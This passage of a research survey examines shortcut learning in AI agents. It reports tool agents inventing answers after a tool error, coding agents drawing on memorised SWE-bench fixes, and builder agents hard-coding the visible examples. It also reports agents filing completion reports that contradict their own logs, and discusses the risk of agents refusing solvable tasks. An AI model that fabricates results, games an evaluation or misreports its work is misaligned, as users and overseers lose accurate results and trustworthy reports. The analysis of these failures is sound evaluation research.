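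Lv and colleagues conclude that both agents had learned the order of calls as a fixed sequence. The imitation-trained agent's earlier scores support this. After 200, 400 and 600 steps it scored between 13% and 17%, below the untrained model's 20.2%, although its closed-setting score was more than twice the untrained model's. Its score then jumped to 39.7% at step 800, and the researchers do not explain why. At step 600 the agent trained by reinforcement learning was nearly 30 points ahead of the imitation-trained agent, but by the end the gap between them was four points.

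Besides reversing the order, the test renamed at least one of the reversed tools and changed several tools at once. The new names are unlikely to be the main cause of the reward-trained agent's drop, since it scored between 79% and 92% in tests that renamed one tool. But the reversed tasks may simply be harder, since the untrained model also lost about a third of its score. Lv and colleagues write that the agents often assumed the old order still held, but the logs they print for this tier come from other tests.

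The reward-trained agent could take a new route when the old one still worked. When the researchers added a tool that combined two steps of the usual sequence, this agent sometimes used it and made fewer calls, with little loss of accuracy. The imitation-trained agent almost never did. The reward-trained agent had therefore not memorised one complete sequence for each kind of task, and it had more difficulty when the links it had learned no longer existed.

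### An error after which the agent should stop

In the internalisation test, a tool needed for the task returns a message that it is unavailable, and no other tool can do the job. The agent should then say that it cannot complete the task. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of cases and the imitation-trained agent in 0.2%. Lv and colleagues plot the reward-trained agent's refusal rate without giving the number, and describe it as limited. They used another language model, DouBao, to judge which replies were refusals.

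In the printed logs, the imitation-trained agent received the error, wrote that it had calculated the distance with the tool, and gave an answer of 10343.2 metres. The reward-trained agent wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable and that it would assume a distance of about 10,000 metres, then gave 10000.0 as its final answer. A person who reads the whole reply can see that this is a guess, but a program that reads only the answer field gets no sign of that. In another run, the reward-trained agent noticed the same error and correctly declined to answer.

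Lv and colleagues attribute the reward-trained agent's behaviour to its reward. Every training task had an answer. An agent that admits it can't finish scores at most 0.2, for the format. An agent that guesses in the right format scores, on average, 0.2 plus 0.8 times the chance that the guess is correct, so guessing never scores lower than admitting failure. Always answering is then a shortcut, because it suits every training task but fails on impossible ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward.

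In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with rewards for correct answers to maths problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. After training, the refusal rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Trained this way, the model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, a kind it had not trained on. The models used no tools, but the result supports the idea that rewarding only answers teaches a model to answer even when a question has no answer.

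The agent's instructions may also contribute. The protocol in Lv and colleagues' system prompt limits the agent to one call at a time and explains how to format calls and present the final answer, but it has no rule for tasks that can't be done. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, show that such a rule can greatly reduce fabrication without any training. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every call return something unusable. The model invented a value, or a false reason for withholding one, in 14.1% of cases. The rate fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to state first whether the retrieval had failed. Lv and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

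General-purpose models usually report a failure when the tool returns an explicit error. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers under the same main prompt when the reply carried an error status. When the reply had a success status but the value was blacked out, the rate of dishonest answers was 45.3%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in four other models working with real files and databases. When the system denied permission to a resource, the agents reported failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3%. Lv and colleagues' trained agents invented answers after an explicit error, which is the easier case for most of these models. Adding error labels to tools can't prevent every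 invented answer, because a search tool cannot detect its own failure, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out.

### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning

Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), keeps imitation training but alters some of the recordings in three ways:

- **Unexpected feedback.** After a call, the recording shows a message that redirects the agent to another tool or rejects an outdated value. The agent then makes a corrected call and receives a normal result.
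- **Unsolvable tasks.** A tool returns a fatal error, no alternative exists, and the recording ends with a refusal.
- **Changed names.** A language model rewrites tool names and descriptions with synonyms or small additions.

In the standard mixture, 30% of the training data is altered. The researchers also trained agents with one kind of alteration at a time. The table shows the results at 800 steps. The first three columns of figures give the percentage change in accuracy from the closed setting, and the last gives the refusal rate after a fatal error.

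| Training data | Name trap | Redirection | Reasoning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Changed names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each change to the recordings mainly fixes the failure it targets. An agent that has learned to recover from unexpected messages still almost never refuses an impossible task, and an agent that has learned to refuse still ignores redirections. Since the model, the training method and the number of steps stayed the same, this is good evidence that gaps in the recordings cause much of the trouble.

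The name trap provides the best evidence that PAFT teaches something general. The altered names and descriptions used in training kept their meaning, so the agent had not practised with a familiar tool whose function had changed. The redirection and refusal results are less surprising because the training recordings also contained redirections and fatal errors, although the researchers say they generated the alterations without knowing the specific variations in the test set.

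The changes are relative, not in percentage points. For the name trap, −50.4 means that the score fell by 50.4%, from 82.3% in the closed setting to 40.8% with the price tool, a drop of 41.5 points. The baseline for the PAFT agents is less clear because the study doesn't give their closed-setting scores. After 200 steps, PAFT's change in the name trap was +28.6, and it would be odd for an agent to do that much better in a trap than on ordinary tasks. The figure makes more sense if the baseline is the ordinary imitation-trained agent at the same step, which scored only 65.6% in the closed setting. The PAFT agent would then have scored about 84% in the trap after 200 steps and about 79% after 800. On that reading, the change is positive because the comparison agent was weak, not because the trap made the tasks easier.

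Two of the other columns don't match the study's detailed results. Lv and colleagues label the reasoning column as the reversed-order test, but −28.0 is the ordinary agent's result when the subject changed from maps to medical registration. Its result with the order reversed was −51.8. It is therefore uncertain whether PAFT helps with reversed tools. For redirection, the detailed results range from −20.9 to −40.6 across the three tools, and none is −45.3. The improvement on redirection is probably real, given its size, but the exact starting point is unknown.

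The researchers also varied the share of altered recordings. With 20% altered, the agent refused 90.4% of impossible tasks and lost 6.9% in the name trap. With 40%, the figures were 96.4% and 5.3%. They recommend 30%, which did best on all four measures. But the differences between 30% and 40% are small, and the researchers report no spread across repeated training runs, so chance could account for them.

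### Refusing tasks that the agent could finish

A 99.6% refusal rate on impossible tasks is useful only if the agent still attempts the possible ones, since an agent that refused everything would score 100%. PAFT's agent clearly doesn't refuse everything. If it scored about 79% in the name trap, where every task has a solution, it refused at most about a fifth of those tasks. Lv and colleagues do not report how many it refused.

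The agent may also have learned a new shortcut. In the fatal-error test, the tool replies "The tool is not available." In the earlier test, where a spare tool exists but the message doesn't mention it, the reply is "This tool is unavailable now". The two messages mean the same thing, so the agent can tell the cases apart only by checking its list of tools. An agent that stopped whenever a tool was unavailable and the message named no replacement would pass both the refusal test and the redirection test, but would give up on tasks it could finish with the spare tool. The study doesn't report PAFT's results on the test that would reveal this.

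The ablation can't rule out excessive refusal either. The agent trained only on unsolvable tasks did slightly better on redirection than the ordinary agent, but the ordinary agent already got most of the redirected tasks wrong. If the new agent refused those tasks instead of inventing answers, its accuracy would not change.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, uses a paired design to measure both excessive and insufficient refusal. This design would also suit PAFT, with each fatal error matched to a similar case in which another tool can complete the task. Song and colleagues' maths experiment suggests that teaching a model to refuse may modestly reduce its accuracy. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on one set of school problems and from 57% to 50% on a competition set, and stayed at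 72% on a third set. These figures do not separate unnecessary refusals from ordinary mistakes.

### Real tools and larger models

Lv and colleagues tested whether the sandbox itself had caused the failures by replacing the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap and retraining both agents. The imitation-trained agent again ignored redirections, the reward-trained agent again followed them, and both still rarely refused after a fatal error. This makes it less likely that the failures depended on artificial distances or formats. However, only one of the twelve tools was live, and the model and kinds of question were the same as before.

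Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually followed a redirection before imitation training and rarely did so afterwards, which shows that narrow training can damage abilities a model already has. The results from this one model are weaker evidence for a general ranking of the two training methods, because the reward-trained agent had seen errors and the imitation-trained agent had not. The evidence on PAFT is also limited, because Lv and colleagues applied it only to imitation training and did not try to correct the reward-trained agent's guessing.

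Larger and newer models without this narrow training can also fail to recognise an impossible task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that all the successful attempts had used. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample had become impossible. The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the nine, with 73.9%. These agents received no error message and had to notice that a tool was missing, so the figures aren't directly comparable with refusals after a fatal error. Larger models didn't always do better. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest Qwen model in the test, went ahead with 44.7%, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B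 did so with 24.3%.

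## Coding agents that recognise a familiar repository

An agent can learn a shortcut from its model's original training as well as from later fine-tuning. Models learn to program largely from public code, and the best-known tests of coding agents use the same code. During a test, an agent may therefore fix a bug because its model has already seen the repository (a software project's files and their history), the bug report or even the fix. That memory doesn't help it with a company's private code.

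This problem centres on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports or feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub) from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. It solves the issue only if the changed code passes every test in a hidden set. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the change has not broken anything else.

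### Why OpenAI stopped reporting scores

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the remaining tests reject correct fixes and that models have seen some of the answers in training.

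To check the tests, engineers examined 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One issue asks for a feature in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so an agent that adds the feature under another function name fails. An agent that solved every issue except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve without shortcuts.

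Faulty tests also make memorisation more useful, because a model trained on the original fix may supply details that the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an "edit_only" parameter, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

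OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each issue for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned the changed line of code and its line number for one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI does not report how many issues each model recalled, but it concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training.

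OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and left the flagged ones out of the headline scores for its Opus 4.7 model.

### What models recall without seeing the code

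In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of SWE-bench Verified several models remember. Human experts split each issue's description into pieces, ordered from general to specific. They gave the model the issue's identifier and a few of the pieces, but no access to the repository, the fix or the tests. They checked each reply for correct details that had not been in the prompt, then either revealed more of the description or asked the model for more concrete details.

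The experts sorted what the model recalled into three levels: the files or functions involved, the logic of the fix, and the contents of the patch (the change to the code) or its tests. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the issues and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%.

The 65% appears to include issues where a model named only the right file or function. Someone who knows Django well could often guess these from a bug report, and Chen and colleagues did not run the memory test on new issues to see how often guessing works. Two earlier studies made such comparisons. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models an issue's text and the project's name and asked which file needed fixing. The best model was right for 76% of the Verified issues, while no model did much better than 55% on issues from other popular Python projects.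 Guessing therefore explains much of the score, but not all of it.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a larger gap with two older Claude models. Given only the issue's text, the models named every file in the fix for 63% to 65% of Verified issues, but for only 8% to 19% of issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new ones. Naming every file is harder when a fix involves several, so part of this gap may come from differences in how many files the fixes change. Counting the issues where the models named at least one correct file is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large, at 71% to 73% for Verified and 30% to 39% for SWE-rebench.

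### Four ways to disguise a repository

A model that remembers a fix might also be able to work it out. To test whether agents depend on familiar details, Chen and colleagues changed how each repository looks while keeping what the code does. They made four kinds of change:

1. They reworded the issue. One language model paraphrased and reordered the text and removed unnecessary details, and another checked that no requirement had been lost.
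2. They renamed the project's files, folders, classes and functions. The method splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently. "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", so Django's "QuerySet" class becomes "LedgerSuite", and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Python's own names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
3. They shuffled the order of functions and classes within a file, except where one definition has to come before another for the code to load.
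4. They had a coding agent rewrite the code near the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, including the bug.

The real files keep their names because a program translates the names for the agent, as in Gu and colleagues' test with tool names. To save time and money, the researchers applied the third and fourth changes only to files or code that the original fix had altered.

The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the shuffled and rewritten versions before the agent started. They kept a version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Human reviewers also compared 100 random samples of each kind of change with the originals and confirmed that the task and the information needed to solve it were equivalent. These checks show that the bug and the standard for fixing it stayed the same, but not that a programmer with no memory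 of the project would find the new version equally easy to read. For example, "LedgerSuite" is a less helpful name than "QuerySet" for a class that handles database queries.

### What the disguise cost

Chen and colleagues tested four models in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the agent acts by running terminal commands. They made three differently altered versions of each repository and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

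| Repository version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Reworded issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | not tested |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | not tested |
| Shuffled definitions | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | not tested |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | not tested |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |

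With all four changes, success rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for the three models that attempted all 500 issues. Gemini's fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage.

New names lowered success the most for each of these three models. They account for DeepSeek's whole drop and for 6.4 of the 11.2 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost. Shuffling and rewriting also had clear effects on GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the issue made little or no difference, so the agents did not seem to need the exact text of the bug report.

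The agents also needed more actions per issue. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. They read about three and a half times as much text, counting everything the harness resent at each step. Exploration accounted for 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. This includes moving around the repository, searching it, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Editing and testing made up most of the rest.

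On one Django issue, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the one with altered names, though it submitted the same patch in both. Django automatically creates methods with names like "get_status_display", and the bug was that these overwrote methods a programmer had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for this pattern in the folder "django/db/models" and soon found the faulty code. In the altered repository, the folder was called "storage_engine/object_models" and the method pattern was "render_%s_label". There, the agent listed files, searched the source code and tests for methods related to "display", and read configuration files before it settled on a fix.

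Memory may not explain all of that difference. The agent apparently still looked for "display" when the code used "label", perhaps because the issue calls the method "get_FOO_display", a placeholder that the renaming program did not match to the code. Any programmer would take longer to find a bug if the report and the code used different words for the same thing.

DeepSeek explored the original repositories most and lost the least performance when familiar names disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more can recover better from this change. That is plausible, but DeepSeek was also the strongest of the models tested on all 500 issues, so a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of exploration from that of general ability.

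### Issues that the model could not have seen

If the altered repositories are just harder to work with, agents should do worse in them even on issues they can't remember. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the same four changes to 110 SWE-rebench issues posted after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 issues (17.27%) both with and without the changes. With them, it took an average of 17.1 actions, up from 15.8, and read 22% more text.

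The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder. The unchanged success rate is weak evidence for this because it is based on only 19 successes. The same model lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, but a loss of that proportion here would be four or five issues, which chance differences between runs could hide. The new issues that a model can solve may also be ones where the bug is easy to find under any name.

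The extra work is better evidence because it was measured on all 110 issues, not just the 19 that the model solved. The changes increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new issues. If strange names caused equal trouble everywhere, these figures should be closer. Chen and colleagues also report that the extra work was greater in old and widely used repositories, which the model is more likely to have seen in training. The 8% may be roughly how much work unfamiliar names add when an agent has no memory of the repository, though the two sets of issues differ in other ways and the researchers ran this control on only one model.

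### How much of the score is memory

With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini kept 76% of its original score, GPT-5.1 kept 81% and DeepSeek kept 92%. Most of these agents' performance on the benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the code looking familiar. The experts found leakage in more than 65% of issues, so even after the names had changed, the agents must also have solved many issues that they partly remembered.

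The drop may overstate the role of memory, because some of the loss could come from less helpful names. It may also understate it, because disguising the code doesn't erase what a model knows. For example, one of the fixes recovered in OpenAI's test makes Django's login code stop early if the username or password is missing. A model that remembers this fix can apply it whatever the function is called. The agent may also recognise Django from the code's structure, since the researchers left most of the code in its original order and form.

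If memory causes the drop, the drop should be largest for issues where the model recalled the patch and smallest where it recalled nothing. Chen and colleagues could have checked this with the results of their own memory test, but their study does not compare these groups. Gemini's large drop on the most heavily leaked issues fits the prediction, but nobody tested Gemini on the other 200 issues.

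What the model remembers also matters. A developer might reasonably want an agent to know where Django keeps its database code, because that helps with any work on Django, whereas remembering the fix for one old bug helps only in the test. Chen and colleagues' changes affect both kinds of memory at once. Liang and colleagues removed the functions that a fix had changed, asked models to write them again, and measured how many runs of five consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the original fix. The highest match was 34.9% for SWE-bench Verified, but 18.2% for more recent issues from the same projects, about the same as for one of the outside benchmarks. This suggests that the models remember particular pieces of code, in addition to being generally familiar with the projects.

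Weak tests, like memory, can make a score too high. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. An agent can write such a patch without having seen the issue before, so removing memorised issues from the benchmark would not correct this error.

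### Changes that make the agent search further

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also altered the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, but to test whether agents can connect information from several files. They had noticed that GPT-5 read only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and their changes made it much harder to solve an issue that way. They routed imports, the lines by which one file uses code from another, through a chain of four extra files. They also renamed the file that needed fixing, placed similar-looking fakes beside it, and moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files. They checked that the program still worked and that the original fix still solved the issue.

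The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, and the average number of files they read rose from 4.77 to 13.24. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop in success rate, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 had the largest, from 38.4% to 18.2%.

This 17-point average drop is bigger than any in Chen and colleagues' study, but it is weaker evidence about memory. An agent that had never seen the project would also have to follow the extra links and rule out the fakes. Li and colleagues did not test their changes on new issues, so they cannot separate the effect of this added work from that of losing familiar cues. They interpret the drop as a weakness in reasoning across files, which fits what they changed.

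Li and colleagues also deleted a link from the chain of imports and asked the agent to restore it. GPT-5 succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in 81.9% when the prompt explained in general terms how the researchers had rearranged the repository, without revealing the answer. The agent could do most of these repairs once it knew what kind of structure to look for. Real repositories rarely contain fake copies and four-step import chains, so failing to suspect them may be a reasonable habit, even though it led to failures in this experiment.

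Milder changes have smaller effects. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code with random combinations of 14 techniques, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables and adding code that never runs. They tested four models in two harnesses on 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found modest effects when they shuffled or rewrote code without renaming the project's files and classes.

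The harness also affected how robust a model was. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, but the most brittle in another harness, OpenCode. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used only mini-swe-agent, so their model rankings may not hold in other harnesses.

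## Coding agents that build for the examples they were shown

A coding agent can find a shortcut in the examples that come with a job, even if it remembers nothing about the repository. This matters when people ask coding agents to build other agents. For example, a company might describe the questions that a database agent should answer and supply two sample questions. The coding agent can write a program that follows the description, or one that handles little beyond the two samples.

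In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 jobs of this kind and tested the results on cases they had not seen. The paper calls the coding agent the "builder" and the agent it hands over the "delivered agent".

### How the test works

Ten creation tasks start from an empty folder, and the builder has to write a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten editing tasks start from the code of an existing agent, such as the coding agents OpenHands and Aider, and the builder has to add new features without breaking the old ones. Five optimization tasks start from a working agent, and the builder tries to raise its score on an existing benchmark.

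The builder receives a written requirement that covers the agent's purpose, inputs and outputs, constraints and available resources. For each creation and editing task, it also gets two visible examples, called development cases. It can submit up to ten versions of a new agent or five of an edit, and after each one it receives scores and comments on the two examples. The evaluators then freeze the delivered agent and run it on six held-out cases. All delivered agents in a group call the same language model, so the score reflects what the builder wrote.

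A run scores zero if the delivered agent crashes, exceeds its time limit or produces no readable result. Otherwise, a language model grades the result out of 100, using a rubric based on the requirement. For the PDF translator, 70 points depend on the translated content and 30 on things like page layout and a viewer that links each paragraph to its translation.

Wang and colleagues define the gap between demonstrated and delivered performance as the score on the development cases minus the score on the held-out cases. An agent that scores 95 on the visible examples and 15 on the others has a gap of 80 points. For optimization tasks, the main measure is how much of the distance to a perfect score the builder covers:

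100 × (new score − starting score)/(100 − starting score)

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a web research agent's held-out score from 4 to 35, gaining 31 of the 96 available points (32.3%).

### Low scores on new cases

The table gives the average held-out results for five models, all run in OpenAI's Codex harness. The last column is the percentage from the formula above.

| Builder | Creation | Editing | Optimization |
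|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Of the 50 creation runs, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50. Qwen3.6 scored zero on editing because it never submitted anything. It usually ended its session just after announcing a plan.

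This was hard to detect from scores on the visible examples. Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of 90 or more, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's edits scored 100 on the examples and 28.3 on the held-out cases.

### A database agent built for two requests

One of those eleven runs produced an obvious shortcut. The task was to build an agent that analyses databases, and Qwen3.6 wrote a single 2,073-line program that never called the language model available to it. The program searched each request for phrases from the two visible examples. It treated a request containing "recognized net sales" or "decline by market" as a sales question, and one containing "adoption" or "active_organization" as an adoption question. It then ran database queries written for the matching example, with the quarter's dates and the refund cutoff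 fixed in the code.

The program's average score on the two examples rose from 38 to 99 during development and finished at 96. The dashboard switched between two prewritten panels instead of generating its contents from the data, a problem the final comments hinted at.

The program scored zero on all six held-out requests, which asked for other analyses of other databases. On five of them, it stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". On the sixth, it stopped because the database had no table called "organizations". That request presumably contained one of the adoption phrases, which would have triggered a query meant for a different database.

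The shortcut is unusually easy to confirm because it is written in the code, whereas habits learned in training have to be inferred from tests. The program's failure is also easier to notice than the refund agent's, because its first user would probably see an error message.

Stronger models had similar gaps on this task. In a later set of repeated builds, two database agents built by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 on the examples but 11.0 and 6.5 on the held-out cases. Wang and colleagues classify these gaps as overfitting too, meaning the builder fitted its agent too closely to the examples, though the scores alone could not establish that.

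### How much of the gap is overfitting

An agent can score much higher on the examples than on the held-out cases even if its builder took no shortcut. If the builder implements only half of the requirement and the examples happen to test that half, the agent will do well on the examples and badly elsewhere. The held-out cases may also be harder, because they were designed to include parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

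Wang and colleagues examined the code and logs to separate these causes. AI systems proposed labels, which the researchers then reviewed. They found that agents had fitted their work to the visible cases in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered something and in 14 of the 25 optimization runs. They give no such count for creation runs.

The optimization tasks allow a cleaner comparison because both sets of cases come from the same pool. The builders' changes raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Chance contributes to this difference, since the evaluators keep whichever version scored highest in development. In 19 of the 25 runs, that version solved at most one more case than the next best, so some versions were probably selected by luck.

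On PinchBench, a benchmark of office and research tasks, the instructions prohibited builders from hard-coding the examples, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote separate procedures for the kinds of task it had seen and chose between them by keyword. This raised the development score by 8.1 points, even though one visible task fell from 97 to 0 and another from 99 to 5. The held-out score dropped from 55.8 to 40.6. That drop is weak evidence by itself, because the unmodified starting agent scored anywhere from 21.3 to 67.7 on the same 40 tasks in repeated measurements.

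The same builder made a more useful change to a web research agent. After every development case scored zero, it found that its code lacked the authorization needed for model and search calls. It restored the authorization, made the agent better at reading responses and revised its research instructions. The held-out score rose from 18 to 46. The missing authorization would have broken the agent on any question, so the repair helped with new questions too.

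### Agents that crash or do nothing

Many delivered agents failed before anyone could judge how well they generalised. In the creation tasks with execution records, 157 of 270 held-out runs (58.1%) ended in a crash, a timeout or another invalid result. Nearly half of these failures happened within one second, mostly in Qwen3.6's agents. Common causes were errors reading the input and attempts to install software in a folder that the evaluators had made read-only. The total includes the database program's six crashes, so some invalid runs are also cases of overfitting. Some other agents checked their own output, rejected it and reported the failure, which is better than handing over a bad result.

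Code can also look complete but do little when it runs. A language model reviewed the source code of every new agent without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, the agents that later scored zero averaged 44.2 in this review and the rest averaged 45.8, so the review barely distinguished the two groups.

In 28 of the 33 editing runs that delivered an edit, at least one requested feature was missing, never called or only partly implemented. One edit to OpenWiki, an agent that writes documentation, ran without errors on every held-out case but left four of the five required output types empty. In one case, an edit to the assistant OpenClaw made 53 calls through its new feature, and OpenClaw rejected all of them.

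Builders also left some known faults unfixed. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten editing runs, the feedback identified a rule that the agent was breaking, and the final version still broke it on held-out cases. These failures look more like an inability to fix the problem than a shortcut, because the problem was already visible during development.

### Reports that claim too much

Some builders also reported work they had not done. Wang and colleagues compared each final report with the builder's own actions, files and feedback. They did not count a report as false just because the agent later failed a held-out case. Six of 42 reports on creation tasks and three of 19 on optimization tasks contradicted these records. Builders claimed to have finished in 40 of the reports, including all nine that contradicted the records, and admitted a failure or unfinished work in the other 21.

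Qwen3.6, for instance, said that its web research agent was complete and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the grader had given both examples 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. Another of the nine may be simple confusion. GPT-5.5 described improvements from the fourth version of its agent, but the evaluators had kept the third, which had scored higher and lacked those improvements.

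Delivered agents also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 editing runs, the agent described results that its own logs or files contradicted. The OpenWiki agent that produced four empty outputs declared its work complete.

False reports are common outside benchmarks too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This measure is broader than AgentSWE's because it counts a report with even one wrong detail. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which a developer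 objected to or corrected an agent's work. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 23% of them, and its share grew over time even as such episodes became rarer overall.

An agent's report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with only the agent's reports could answer 52.0% of the questions, compared with 92.7% for readers with the full record.

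### More examples, advice and time

Wang and colleagues varied the conditions on two creation tasks, PDF translation and turning documents into slides. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built three agents under each condition. The first three rows of the table use four held-out cases per task and the last three use all six, so the rows for the two-example condition differ even though the agents are the same.

| Condition | PDF translation | Slides |
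|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Two examples | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Four examples | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| Two examples, no advice | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| Two examples and a prescribed design | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| Two examples and an instruction to test | 48.9 | 31.2 |

Agents built with two examples did much better than those built with none. Builders receive official feedback only on their examples, so a builder with none can't learn from the evaluators that its agent crashes. The benefit may come from this feedback as much as from the content of the examples. Four examples were no better than two on average, but the scores for PDF translation with four examples had a standard deviation of 28.8. With that much variation, three builds are too few to show whether the extra examples help.

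The prescribed design listed the parts an agent should have and how they should connect. It made almost no difference to PDF translation but sharply lowered the slides score. Builders given the testing instruction had to write at least six varied cases of their own, run the agent on them and fix general faults. The PDF score rose by about ten points, within the normal variation between builds. The average slides score hardly changed, but the three scores were closer together.

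In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt all ten creation tasks and let each delivered agent run for 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600. The builders' agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the held-out cases. A third of the held-out runs produced no valid result, though none reached the new limit. Lack of time had not been the main problem in the original experiment either, since only 15 of its 270 runs had timed out.

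### Whether two examples are enough

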